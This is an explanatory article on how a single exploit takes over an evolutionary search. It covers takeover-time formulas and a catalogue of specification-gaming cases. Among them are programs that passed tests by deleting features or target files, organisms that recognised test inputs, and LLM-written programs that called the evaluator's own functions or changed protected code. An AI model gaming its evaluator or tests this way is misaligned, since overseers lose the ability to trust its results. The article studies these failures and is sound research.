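# Loss of population diversity when one exploit dominates an evolutionary search

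## Evolutionary search, exploits and the kinds of diversity

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and breeds new candidates from those that score best. The method suits problems where nobody can write down a good answer directly but a computer can score an attempt. Its main advantage over improving a single candidate step by step is that different members of the population can try different approaches at the same time. That advantage disappears if the descendants of one member replace all the others. The damage is worse when that member earned its score through a flaw in the scoring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a system that evolves algorithms with the help of language models, warns that one such candidate can dominate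 the choice of parents and spread its strategy until further search is "effectively meaningless".

### The evolutionary loop

Most evolutionary algorithms follow the same basic procedure, which Whitacre (2007) gives as pseudocode in *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*. They create and evaluate a population, then repeatedly vary it, evaluate the new candidates and select the ones that continue to the next round.

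Suppose some engineers want a simulated two-legged robot to learn to walk. Each robot has a genome, a list of numbers that fixes the proportions of its body and the timing of its joints. The engineers start with a hundred random genomes. A program called the evaluator runs each robot for fifteen simulated seconds and returns its fitness, the distance in metres between its starting and ending positions. The algorithm then picks parents, with a bias toward high fitness, copies their genomes, and mutates the copies by changing a few numbers at random. Many algorithms also mix the genomes of two parents (crossover). The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the next generation begins.

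Selection pressure is the strength of the bias toward high scorers, and it depends on the selection rule. Whitacre describes several such rules. Under one of them, proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent in any one draw is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. If ninety-nine robots cover one metre and one covers three, the best robot's chance is 3/102, or about 3%. If the engineers score the square of the distance instead, the same robot's chance rises to 9/108, or about 8%, with the same behaviour. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them, so only the order of the scores matters, and larger tournaments mean stronger pressure. A common measure of selection pressure is takeover time, which is how long the best candidate needs to fill the population with its copies.

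This loop selects for distance, not for walking. The engineers chose distance because they want a robot that walks, and a robot that walks well will cover a lot of ground. A robot that walks as they wanted is the intended solution, whatever its score.

### Exploits, premature convergence and deception

A creature can cover distance without walking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments that went in unexpected directions. It concludes that experimenters often overestimate how well a numerical measure captures what they mean by success, and that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often easier than doing the task. In one case close to the example here, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in the early 1990s and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten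 simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over.

A candidate like this is an exploit, meaning that it scores highly through a flaw or gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Much of the recent literature calls this reward hacking. The flaw can be in the choice of measure, even if the code has no errors. Sims's falling creatures obeyed the simulated physics, but the evaluator used speed as a proxy for locomotion. Other exploits tamper with the code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve for mathematics, quotes a user whose run produced a new list type that redefined "length".

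*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) defines premature convergence, an older term for a related failure, as the collapse of a population to copies of one genotype, or to a set of very similar genotypes, before the search has properly explored the space of possibilities. The definition covers any cause, so a population can also converge prematurely on a mediocre candidate that uses no exploit.

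Deception is a property of the fitness function. David Goldberg originally defined a problem as deceptive, in 1987, if small pieces of genome that look good separately do not combine into the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the word more loosely, for any problem in which a reasonable algorithm that follows fitness will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This section uses a sense close to theirs, in which a deceptive fitness function leads the search toward a dead end even though the intended solution would score higher.

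Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated two-legged robot, which they scored by the squared distance it travelled in fifteen seconds. Random controllers fall, and they score higher if they fall farther, which probably does not lead to walking. Walking needs a rhythmic step, but a controller that has only the beginnings of one also falls, and the rhythm adds nothing to its score. Over fifty runs guided by fitness, the best gait covered 6.8 metres, and more than 40% of the runs ended on gaits of fewer than four steps. When they ignored distance and selected for new behaviour instead, the best of fifty runs covered 13.7 metres, so there were much fitter gaits that the fitness-guided runs had not found.

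### Diversity of code, behaviour and scores

"Diversity" can mean variety in the candidates' genomes (or their code, if they are programs), in their behavior, or in their scores. A population can lose one kind while keeping another.

Suppose tall, falling robots have filled the population. Their genomes may still differ a great deal, because mutations to knee timing make no difference to a robot that hits the ground within a second. All hundred robots do the same thing, but a count of distinct genomes would suggest a healthy population. Something similar happens in genetic programming, which evolves programs. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) counted the distinct program trees in each generation before and after simplification. With a high mutation rate, the raw programs tended to stay distinct throughout the run. The number of distinct simplified trees fell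 to around 15 to 25 after 40 to 50 generations.

Conversely, programs in a population can grow alike in structure while their behaviour stays highly varied, as Burke, Gustafson and Kendall (2004) found in *Diversity in Genetic Programming*. For example, two robots could have nearly identical bodies, but one might walk while the other topples because its hip swings slightly too late.

Diversity in code can also be measured at more than one level. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They counted both distinct programs and distinct structures, meaning the control flow with the details blanked out. With one typical prompt, a chain visited 52 programs on average but only 6 structures. Conventional random mutation visited roughly 270 programs and 143 structures.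 The experiment had no selection, so variety can fall without an exploit, or any other high scorer, taking over. Gurkan and colleagues contrast their result with *Digital Red Queen* (2026), in which language models evolved programs to fight one another in the computer game Core War. Those programs converged toward a single general-purpose behaviour, but their code did not converge.

Mathematical results make the point more sharply. Sudholt reviews proofs about a toy problem called TwoMax. A candidate is a string of n zeros and ones, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger:

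TwoMax(x) = max(number of ones in x, number of zeros in x)

The fitness landscape has two equal hills, one with its peak at the all-ones string and the other at the all-zeros string. At each step the algorithm copies a random member of the population and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, where n is the string length. The copy then replaces one of the worst members if it scores at least as well. The question is whether the population ever finds both peaks.

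Banning duplicate genomes forces some variety but does not reliably keep the population on both hills. Once the population contains the all-zeros string, n different strings lie one flip away, each with a fitness of n − 1. The ban allows all of them, and nearly all score higher than any string still climbing the other hill. If the population grows more slowly than the square root of n, the probability of finding both tops within n^(n−2) steps tends to zero as n grows. Banning duplicate scores also fails, even for much larger populations. Each score has one place, so a new string replaces any member with the same score, including one on the other hill. The hill whose top the search reached first easily produces lower-scoring offspring, because almost any flip from the top leads down, while the other hill needs rarer uphill flips. The first hill therefore tends to fill all the places with strings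 that differ in score.

Scores are an especially coarse measure of diversity. When fitness is distance travelled, a robot that falls two metres has the same fitness as one that covers two metres in three careful steps. Much of the work in evolutionary robotics has therefore compared behaviour directly. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* argues that this avoids both computing distances between complicated structures and mistaking different structures for different behaviours.

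### Reaching the intended solution is not always enough

In a deceptive problem, the candidate the designers want would also get the highest score, but the search has trouble reaching it. If a good walker appeared among the falling robots, by luck or because an engineer added it, it would outscore them all and its descendants would spread.

An exploit can remove that agreement. Suppose the physics simulator has a bug that pushes a foot out with too much force when it sinks slightly into the floor. A robot that vibrates its feet against the ground slides forty metres in fifteen seconds, while the best possible walker covers ten. A walker can then appear, work perfectly, and still die out, because selection favours the slider. In terms of fitness, convergence on the slider isn't premature, because the slider outscores every walker and more exploration would at best find a faster slider.

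*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports such a gap among programs that a language model wrote for a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. Some programs did no real scheduling. They searched the running process for the evaluator's own functions, used these to test several answers, and kept whichever scored best. Genuine programs reached a maximum score of about 0.01, while the exploits typically exceeded 0.015. The searches may have missed a better genuine program, but among the candidates available for selection, exploits typically ranked above even the best genuine one.

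*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search that lost a good candidate. The task was to decide which entries a language model should drop from its working memory. In one run, the leading program at iteration 1,073 was a genuine solution of a new kind, but the search later discarded it. The program from iteration 1,264 turned out to be an exploit that had changed code it was supposed to leave alone, so the researchers had to go back and report the earlier program as their result. This was a single run, and the researchers say the good program may have been luck.

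### Four cases

Any attempt to preserve diversity must consider both whether the exploit outscores the intended solution and how behaviours are distinguished. A method that protects different behaviours needs a behaviour descriptor, a few measured features used to determine whether two candidates behave differently. In a maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley used only a robot's final position, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes counted as the same. For their two-legged robot, they recorded the body's position once every second, which distinguishes between gaits that end in the same place.

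Suppose the walker that covers ten metres, the tall robot that falls two metres and the buzzing robot that slides forty all head north. The descriptor could be each robot's position every second, or just the compass direction from its start to its finish.

| | The descriptor separates exploit and walker | The descriptor merges them |
|---|---|---|
| **The exploit scores lower** | Fall (2 m) and walk (10 m); position every second | Fall (2 m) and walk (10 m); compass direction |
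| **The exploit scores higher** | Slide (40 m) and walk (10 m); position every second | Slide (40 m) and walk (10 m); compass direction |

In the falling-robot example, when position is recorded every second, both measurements favour the walking that the designers want. A finished walker scores higher than a robot that falls, and its steady progress is very different from a lurch followed by fourteen seconds on the floor. Evolving one is still difficult, because a half-formed walker that manages one metre scores less than the fall.

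If the descriptor is compass direction, the finished walker still wins on score, but the half-formed walker is now grouped with the robot that falls and scores poorly within that group.

The sliding robot scores higher than the walking one. When the descriptor is the robot's position every second, it distinguishes sliding from walking, so a record of behaviours could contain both. But it doesn't identify walking as the behaviour the engineers wanted, and anyone who picks the top score from that record will pick the slider.

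If the search measures diversity by compass direction, the sliding robot and the walking robot both count as northbound, and the slider goes four times as far. The search then has no measurement that favors keeping the walker.

The same descriptor can distinguish one pair of candidates but not another. Recording the robot's position every second distinguishes a forty-metre slide from a ten-metre walk, but a robot that vibrates its feet more gently and slides at walking pace produces almost the same record as the walker. The ranking of the scores can also change. If the engineers fix the floor bug, the slide may shrink to a metre, making the walker's ten metres the best score again.

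## How one high scorer takes over a population

When the first sliding robot appears in a population of a thousand, the other 999 are still falling, limping or half walking. Takeover time measures how long those other lineages can last. Goldberg and Deb introduced the measure in 1991 in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. They start with one copy of the best candidate in the population, switch off mutation and crossover so that only selection acts, and count the generations until its copies fill the population. Their equations give the best candidate's expected share, which approaches 100% without reaching it, so they stop counting when its copies fill all but one place.

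### Tournament selection

For each place in the next generation, the algorithm holds a tournament of s candidates and copies the winner. Let q be the share of the population that lacks the exploit. If the exploit outscores everything else, a tournament can produce a non-exploit only when all s of its entrants lack the exploit, which has probability q^s. The expected share therefore goes from q to q^s in one generation, and after t generations it is

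q(t) = q(0)^(s^t)

The count starts at q(0) = 1 − 1/N, where N is the population size, and ends at 1/N. Taking logarithms gives s^t × ln(1 − 1/N) = −ln N. For large N, ln(1 − 1/N) is very close to −1/N, so s^t is about N ln N. Taking logarithms again gives

t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

For a thousand robots and tournaments of two, this is (6.91 + 1.93) / 0.69, or about 13 generations. At first almost every slider meets a non-slider, so the number of sliders roughly doubles each generation, but they make up only 3% of the population after five generations. Their share is 23% after eight, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. An engineer who inspects the population every fifteen generations might find no sliders at one inspection and almost all sliders at the next.

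A bigger population delays the takeover only slightly, because takeover time grows roughly with the logarithm of population size. One high scorer would take over a million robots in about 24 generations. Larger tournaments shorten the takeover of a thousand robots to about six generations with four entrants and about three with sixteen.

Goldberg and Deb simulated tournaments of three in a population of 256, and the simulation matched the equation well. The equation assumes that any candidate can meet any other and that each generation completely replaces the last. It also treats the expected result as the actual one, which is a poor approximation while the exploit has only a few copies.

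### Fitness-proportional selection

Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average score. Suppose the exploit scores r times as much as each of the others. Each exploit then leaves r times as many copies as each non-exploit, so the odds (exploits divided by non-exploits) multiply by r every generation. Going from one copy in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000 takes the odds from 1/999 to 999, a factor of about a million:

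t = ln(999²) / ln r ≈ 13.8 / ln r

An exploit that scores 10% more than the rest needs about 145 generations to take over the population, and one that scores ten times as much needs about six. A slider that covers forty metres in a population of walkers that cover ten metres needs ten generations. If the engineers score the square of the distance instead, the ratio of the two scores, r, rises from 4 to 16 and the takeover takes five generations.

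Some evaluator flaws produce far larger ratios. For example, a simulator that divides by a number near zero may report a distance of billions of metres. At r = 10^10, a single generation is enough to reduce the expected share of everything else to about one in ten million.

The formula applies only when scores are positive, r is constant and all the other candidates score the same. Goldberg and Deb also solved the general case, in which each candidate's share after t generations is proportional to its starting share times its score to the power t. Takeover time then depends mostly on how close the runner-up's score is to the winner's. If a thousand scores are evenly spaced from near zero up to the best, the runner-up scores only 0.1% less than the winner, and their approximation gives a takeover time of about 6,900 generations. They concluded that proportional selection is much slower than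 the other schemes they studied. This is true when scores are closely spaced, but proportional selection is faster than those schemes when an exploit scores far above everyone else.

How quickly an exploit spreads can also depend on the zero point of the scores, even when that zero point has nothing to do with the task. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (Bashir, 2011) gives the example of two candidates that score 2 and 4. The second is twice as likely to be selected as the first, but adding one point to both scores cuts the ratio to 1.67.

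### Why ranking slows some takeovers but stops none

Tournaments and linear ranking both use only the order of the scores. Linear ranking sorts the population and gives each candidate an expected number of copies based on its position, with at most two for the best. Goldberg and Deb showed that when the best candidate gets this maximum, linear ranking behaves the same in expectation as tournaments of two. Under both rules, a robot that slides eleven metres when the others walk ten spreads as fast as one with a reported distance of billions of metres.

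| Exploit's score relative to the rest | Generations, proportional selection | Generations, tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 145 | 13 |
| 2 times | 20 | 13 |
| 10 times | 6 | 13 |
| 10^10 times | 1 | 13 |

With a thousand candidates, takeover takes equally long under the two methods when the exploit scores about three times as much as the rest. Ranking slows the takeover when the exploit's advantage is larger than that and speeds it up when the advantage is smaller. It cannot stop the takeover in either case, because the exploit still wins every tournament against a non-exploit. In the equation, q^s is smaller than q whenever q is between zero and one.

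The designers can weaken the pressure further by letting the worse candidate sometimes win. If the better of two candidates wins only 60% of the time, the takeover takes about 69 generations instead of 13. But the same change slows the spread of a good walker. Lehre shows in *Fitness-Levels for Non-Elitist Populations* that when an algorithm doesn't guarantee that the best candidate survives, its efficiency depends critically on strong enough selection pressure.

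Another option is to keep proportional selection but rescale the scores. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (Abel and Rizos, 2014) describes a common convention: a candidate with an average score breeds once and the best breeds twice. In the paper's own search, for models in string theory, letting the best breed about three times worked slightly better. Rescaling caps the early growth of an exploit, however large its score. But the rescaling is linear, so an enormous top score squeezes all the genuine scores together, and a robot that walks ten metres has almost no advantage over one that falls two metres.

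Selection pressure also depends on which candidates the algorithm removes. Many algorithms replace one candidate at a time instead of a whole generation. Rudolph derived exact takeover times for several of these replacement rules in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*. If the algorithm draws two candidates and overwrites the worse with the better, the expected number of draws is N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)). For a thousand candidates, that is about 7,500 draws, equivalent to seven and a half generations. If the winner overwrites the worst member of the whole population instead, the number falls to about 4,100. Goldberg and Deb found that removing the worst member is a strong form of selection by itself. Even if the algorithm ignores scores when it picks parents, the number of copies of the best candidate multiplies by about 2.7 for every N new candidates.

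Rudolph warns against judging a rule by takeover time alone. Overwriting the worst member gives a short takeover, but the exploit is rare for most of that time. By Rudolph's formula, other candidates make up an average of 83% of a population of 1,000 until the takeover is complete, compared with 50% under the tournament rule. The other lineages therefore lose less breeding time than the takeover times of 4,100 and 7,500 suggest.

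### Chance loss of a new exploit

These takeover times apply only if the exploit survives its first few generations. Rudolph, in *On Takeover Times in Spatially Structured Populations*, credits Thomas Bäck with observing that Goldberg and Deb implicitly assume this in their calculations. If the last copy can disappear, the average takeover time may be infinite, and the probability of a takeover has to be calculated separately.

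Consider a single slider under tournaments of two. A thousand tournaments each have about a 0.2% chance of including it, so it leaves two copies on average, and the actual number closely follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that it leaves none is e^(−2), or 13.5%. Its copies can also fail later. Let x be the chance that the whole lineage eventually dies out. That happens only if the lineage of every copy dies out, which for an average of m copies gives

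x = e^(−m(1 − x))

For m = 2, x is about 0.20, so roughly one new exploit in five disappears. The calculation treats the copies as independent, which is reasonable while they are rare. With ten copies in the population, the chance of losing them all is about one in eight million.

Tournaments of four cut the risk that an exploit dies out to about 2%. Under proportional selection, the risk depends on how far the exploit outscores the rest. An exploit that scores 1.1 times as much dies out about 82% of the time, while one that scores ten times as much almost never does. Rudolph also considered a rule in which the better of two candidates overwrites a randomly chosen member, even if that member is the best. Under that rule, the best candidate died out in almost half of the runs.

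Chance can also remove lineages that have no disadvantage. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, isolated this effect by giving every candidate the same score. When each draw is independent, about 37% of candidates leave no copy in a given generation. With proportional selection, their populations of 100 became uniform after an average of 205 generations, and their populations of 400 after 818. Under tournaments of two, an exploit fills a population of 400 in about 11 generations. So chance alone is unlikely to be the cause when a population that size loses its variety within a few dozen generations.

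### Rediscovery, elitism and mutation

A one-in-five chance of loss offers little protection if the exploit is easy to find. If the search discovers it three times independently, the chance that all three lineages die out is below 1%. Even the exploit with a 10% margin under proportional selection is more likely than not to have established itself after four discoveries.

Many algorithms also use elitism, which guarantees the highest-scoring candidate a place in the next generation. Bashir explains that designers add it to proportional selection because random draws might otherwise lose a promising candidate. Elitism protects an exploit as reliably as a good walker if the exploit has the highest score. In *On Replacement Strategies in Steady State Evolutionary Algorithms*, Smith applies the word to replacement rules that never delete the last member of the fitter class. These rules make a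 takeover certain when selection acts alone.

More even sampling has a similar effect. Stochastic universal sampling makes all its selections with equally spaced pointers, positioned by a single random number. Gulayeva and colleagues note that each candidate therefore gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. An exploit with an expected 1.1 copies gets at least one, whereas independent draws would often give it none.

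Mutation hinders the exploit by damaging some of its copies. Suppose a share u of a slider's offspring inherit a broken version of the slide. Under tournaments of two, the average number of working copies falls from 2 to 2(1 − u), so the exploit can spread only if u is below one half. With u at 10%, the chance of early loss rises from 20% to about 27%. If the exploit survives, the share of robots without a working slide settles at u/(1 − u), or about 11%, assuming mutation never repairs a broken one. Abel and Rizos derive a similar limit for proportional selection. The 11% are damaged descendants of the slider, so the older lineages have still disappeared.

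Goldberg and Deb's model also holds every score fixed. In a real search, r may rise if mutation improves the slide as it spreads, or fall if the walkers improve. Under tournament selection, these changes matter only if they alter the ranking of scores.

### What disappears with the losing lineages

Losing the robots that fell did little harm, but the population also lost partly developed walkers. One might have had a useful hip rhythm and another the right leg length, and crossover could have combined them. Once every robot descends from the same slider, any two parents have almost identical genomes, so crossover produces little variation.

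Only mutation can then bring the missing pieces back. Goldberg and Deb point out that the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of genes that must be right together. If one copy in a hundred mutates a particular gene to the value it needs, three such genes change together in one copy in a million. A population of a thousand would need about a thousand generations to produce that many copies. Five genes would take about ten million generations. The wait is much shorter if each change improves the score by itself, but the first changes often do not.

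If a walker did reappear, it would almost certainly be gone in the next generation unless the algorithm protected it. Under tournaments of two, one walker among 999 sliders reproduces only if the same tournament draws it twice, which happens about once in a thousand generations.

The takeover also spreads genes unrelated to the exploit. If the first slider happened to have one leg shorter than the other, the whole population inherits the uneven legs. Goldberg and Deb describe this as a general source of error, in which genes with little effect on the score spread to the whole population because they happened to occur alongside genes with a large effect.

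These losses matter most if the engineers later fix the bug. A good walker would then win easily, but the search has to start from a thousand near-copies of the slider. According to Abel and Rizos, a population that has gathered around the wrong peak is temporarily no more efficient than random sampling, because it needs a lucky mutation to escape. They revived their stalled searches by briefly raising the mutation rate, and found that changing roughly 10–20% of the genome worked much better than scrambling all of it. This can help after the bug is fixed, but before then selection would favour the best slider again. A copy of the population saved before the takeover would be a better place to restart, since it still contains the half-formed walkers.

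### Competition between neighbours on a grid

In all the calculations so far, a new slider can replace any robot in the population. A cellular genetic algorithm prevents this by placing each candidate in one cell of a grid and letting it compete only with its neighbours. (Fitness sharing, crowding and islands, which a later section covers, limit competition in other ways.)

Simoncini, Verel and colleagues (2006), in *Anisotropic Selection in Cellular Genetic Algorithms*, measured takeover on 4,096-cell grids whose opposite edges join. They gave one cell the best score and all the others zero. In each generation, every cell drew two candidates from itself and the four adjacent cells, and adopted the better one if it scored higher than the current occupant. Only selection changed the population. The table gives their averages over a thousand runs and the number of steps from the starting cell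 to the farthest one.

| Grid | Steps to the farthest cell | Average takeover time (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 83.4 |
| 32 × 128 | 80 | 117.8 |
| 16 × 256 | 136 | 225.0 |
| 8 × 512 | 260 | 449.7 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 514 | 937.1 |
| 2 × 2,048 | 1,025 | 2,101.2 |

Without a grid, one high scorer takes over a population of this size in about 15 generations, according to the tournament formula. The square grid makes the takeover five to six times slower, and the narrowest grid makes it about 140 times slower.

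The delay occurs because a copy surrounded by other copies has no different neighbors left to replace, so a patch of copies grows only at its edge. On the square grid, the number of copies at first grows roughly with the square of time, instead of doubling every generation. On a narrow grid, the copies soon fill the short side, and the patch's two remaining edges then move apart along the long side at a constant speed until they meet.

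Rudolph proved that on any layout that looks the same from every cell, takeover takes at least as many generations as there are steps to the farthest cell, provided that the best candidate cannot die out. He also derived an exact formula for a ring of N cells. If a cell next to the exploit adopts it with probability p in each generation, takeover takes almost exactly N/(2p) generations. With a thousand cells and p = 1/2, it takes about a thousand generations, compared with 13 for unrestricted tournaments of two.

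A walker on the far side of the grid thus has more time to improve, which may save the search if it can eventually outscore the slider. If the slider outscores every possible walker, sliders will only gain cells from walkers. Even two equally good solutions do not stay separate on an ordinary grid. Simoncini and colleagues started two of them far apart on the 64 × 64 grid, and after a thousand generations they had mixed together.

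Slower takeover can also improve the results of a full search, which includes mutation and crossover. Simoncini, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms*, used 20 × 20 grids of candidate solutions to assign facilities to locations, minimising the total of flow times distance. In one run with ordinary tournaments of two, circles of copies had formed around good local solutions by generation 300. By generation 1,000 a single solution had filled the grid, and progress stopped.

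They then weakened selection by letting the worse candidate win some tournaments. Average results were best when the worse candidate won 80–85% of the time. At those settings, takeover under selection alone took 70 to 80 generations. An offspring could not replace a fitter parent, so the search kept its good solutions even with weak selection. Weakening selection further made the results worse. When the worse candidate always won, the grid was still very diverse after 1,500 generations, but good solutions spread too slowly for the search to build on them.

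The direction of spread also matters. In *From cells to islands* (2008), the same group made cells more likely to draw competitors from their own column than from their own row. On the ordinary grid, diversity fell close to zero after about 800 generations. Favouring columns preserved more diversity, and results were best when cells drew competitors from their own column far more often than from neighbouring ones. When exchange between columns became too rare, each column kept its own solution, but solutions from different columns could no longer be combined.

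## Exploits found by evolution in robots, simulators and programs

The takeover formulas apply once an exploit exists. Most evidence that real searches produce exploits is anecdotal, because researchers tend to fix the flaw, repeat the experiment and publish the version that worked. Lehman and colleagues compiled the main collection of these anecdotes. Some experimenters also left their own records, which do not always match the collection.

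Some exploits were possible because the designers chose a measure that the wrong behaviour could satisfy. In other cases the measure was reasonable, but the simulator got the physics wrong or there was a bug in surrounding software, such as a game or a test script.

### Badly chosen measures

Sims's simulated creatures, selected for speed, included tall bodies that gained it by toppling over. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer. Sims kept speed as the measure but made each creature settle before the test, without friction or muscle power, until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so tall bodies could no longer gain speed by falling. Later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped or dragged themselves along.

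Peter Krcah's fix for one exploit led to another. Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, achieved by creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Lehman and colleagues do not say what Krcah did about the poles.

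A better-documented case comes from oil prospecting, where the task was to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The researchers tested their search on echoes computed from an invented underground, so they knew the right answer. Their fitness measure, semblance, checks whether the processed echoes line up horizontally, as they should if the search has assigned the right wave speeds to the rock. Schoenauer and Sebag report in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* that some absurd layouts, with slow rock between very fast layers, scored better than the true one.

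Simulating the waves directly avoided this problem on coarse grids but took too much computing on realistic ones. Schoenauer and Sebag therefore alternated the two measures, using semblance for five to ten generations and then wave simulation for two to five, which eliminated the absurd layouts. Their best results had an average error of about 12% and took 200 hours of computing. Five to ten generations may be too few for one layout to replace all the others, so better lineages may still have been present at each switch, but they report no measurements of this.

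GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the tests it passes. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes an early attempt to repair a web server that attackers could take over through POST, the function that receives data from users. The tests of normal behaviour covered requests for pages but not POST, so GenProg's repair could remove POST entirely and still pass. One more test led to a good repair. In another trial, the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. When researchers limited processor time, evolution produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. According to Lehman and colleagues, better tests or bans on certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs.

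Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, see this as a general problem. Tests cover only part of what a program should do, so one can always write a program that passes them but fails the full, unwritten specification. They also describe a crude repair that did little harm. It closed a security hole in the web language PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 past requests, the share with a different result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether such a repair counts as an exploit depends on what its users wanted.

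Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each new mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying whenever they received those inputs.

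Ofria randomised the inputs, which only partly helped. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then copy faster in the main population. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

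### Simulator errors

Sims's creatures also exploited errors in the simulated physics. The simulator first used Euler's method, which moves a body in small time steps and treats its speed and the forces on it as constant during each step. The resulting errors grow with the speed of the movement. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In the jumping runs, creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

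Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, some of which moved much like the sliding robot from the earlier sections. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their bottom cells could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator detected contact. The simulator then pushed those cells out, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

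In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier with little stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the evaluator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

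Fixing one error can also expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next results also had very low energy but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Software bugs

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play Atari games. In Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms. One network finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random, while the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous best score was about 24,000. The game's original developers did not know about the bug, although they had made a different version of the game.

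The exploit was unreliable. In 30 test games with slightly different starts, the same network scored poorly in 22, so its average was about 263,000. The other two training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described the bug and kept the score in their results. (A later section covers whether noise in the evaluation can help remove fragile exploits.)

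In each round, their algorithm makes 798 mutated copies of a single network, plays one game with each, and combines the mutations of the best 50 into the next network. Each training run is therefore a single lineage, with no others for an exploit to replace. The mutations are weighted only by rank, so by their formula the top copy gets about 8% of the total weight whether it outscores the next copy by ten points or by a million.

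Bugs in test scripts can have the same effect. Weimer describes a case in which two parts of GenProg's testing software interpreted a program's exit code differently. GenProg produced a program that always crashed, and the software recorded the crash as a pass.

Evolution can also exploit a bug in an opponent's program. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

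### The deleted target files

In another program-repair experiment, a candidate scored well if its output was close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues report that one program had deleted all the target files when it ran. Because of how the researchers had written the test function, the missing files gave that program and all its peers perfect scores.

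Candidates benefit from an ordinary exploit only if they inherit it. Here, once one program had deleted the files, another could get a perfect score without sharing any code or recent ancestry with it.

For the story of the disappearing files, Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010). That paper does not mention the incident, but it describes experiments with populations of 40 programs, tournaments of three and at most ten generations. The two processes would look different in a record of such a run. With these settings, the tournament formula predicts that one copy of an ordinary exploit grows to about 3, 8, 20, 35 and finally 40 copies over five generations, if mutation damages none of them. After the files disappear, every program gets a perfect score the next time the evaluator runs it.

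An ordinary exploit reduces diversity by winning its tournaments until the other lineages disappear. If every program has a perfect score, chance decides each tournament and no lineage has an advantage. In the experiments by Gulayeva and colleagues, chance alone took roughly two generations per member to make a population uniform. At that rate, 40 programs would take about 80 generations, much longer than the ten that Schulte and colleagues allowed. The population would keep much of its variety, but a nearly repaired program would breed no more often than a useless one, so selection would no longer guide the search toward a repair.

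The remedies therefore differ. Early in an ordinary takeover, the researchers could delete the few candidates that carry the exploit. Deleting the program that removed the files would not help, because the files would still be missing. But if the researchers restored the files within a few generations and scored every program again, most lineages would still be there, whereas most are gone after a completed takeover.

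If the test environment were reset before each evaluation, the file deletion would help only the programs that inherit it, as an ordinary exploit does. Schulte and colleagues ran candidates in a virtual machine to protect the host computer, but they do not mention resetting it between programs.

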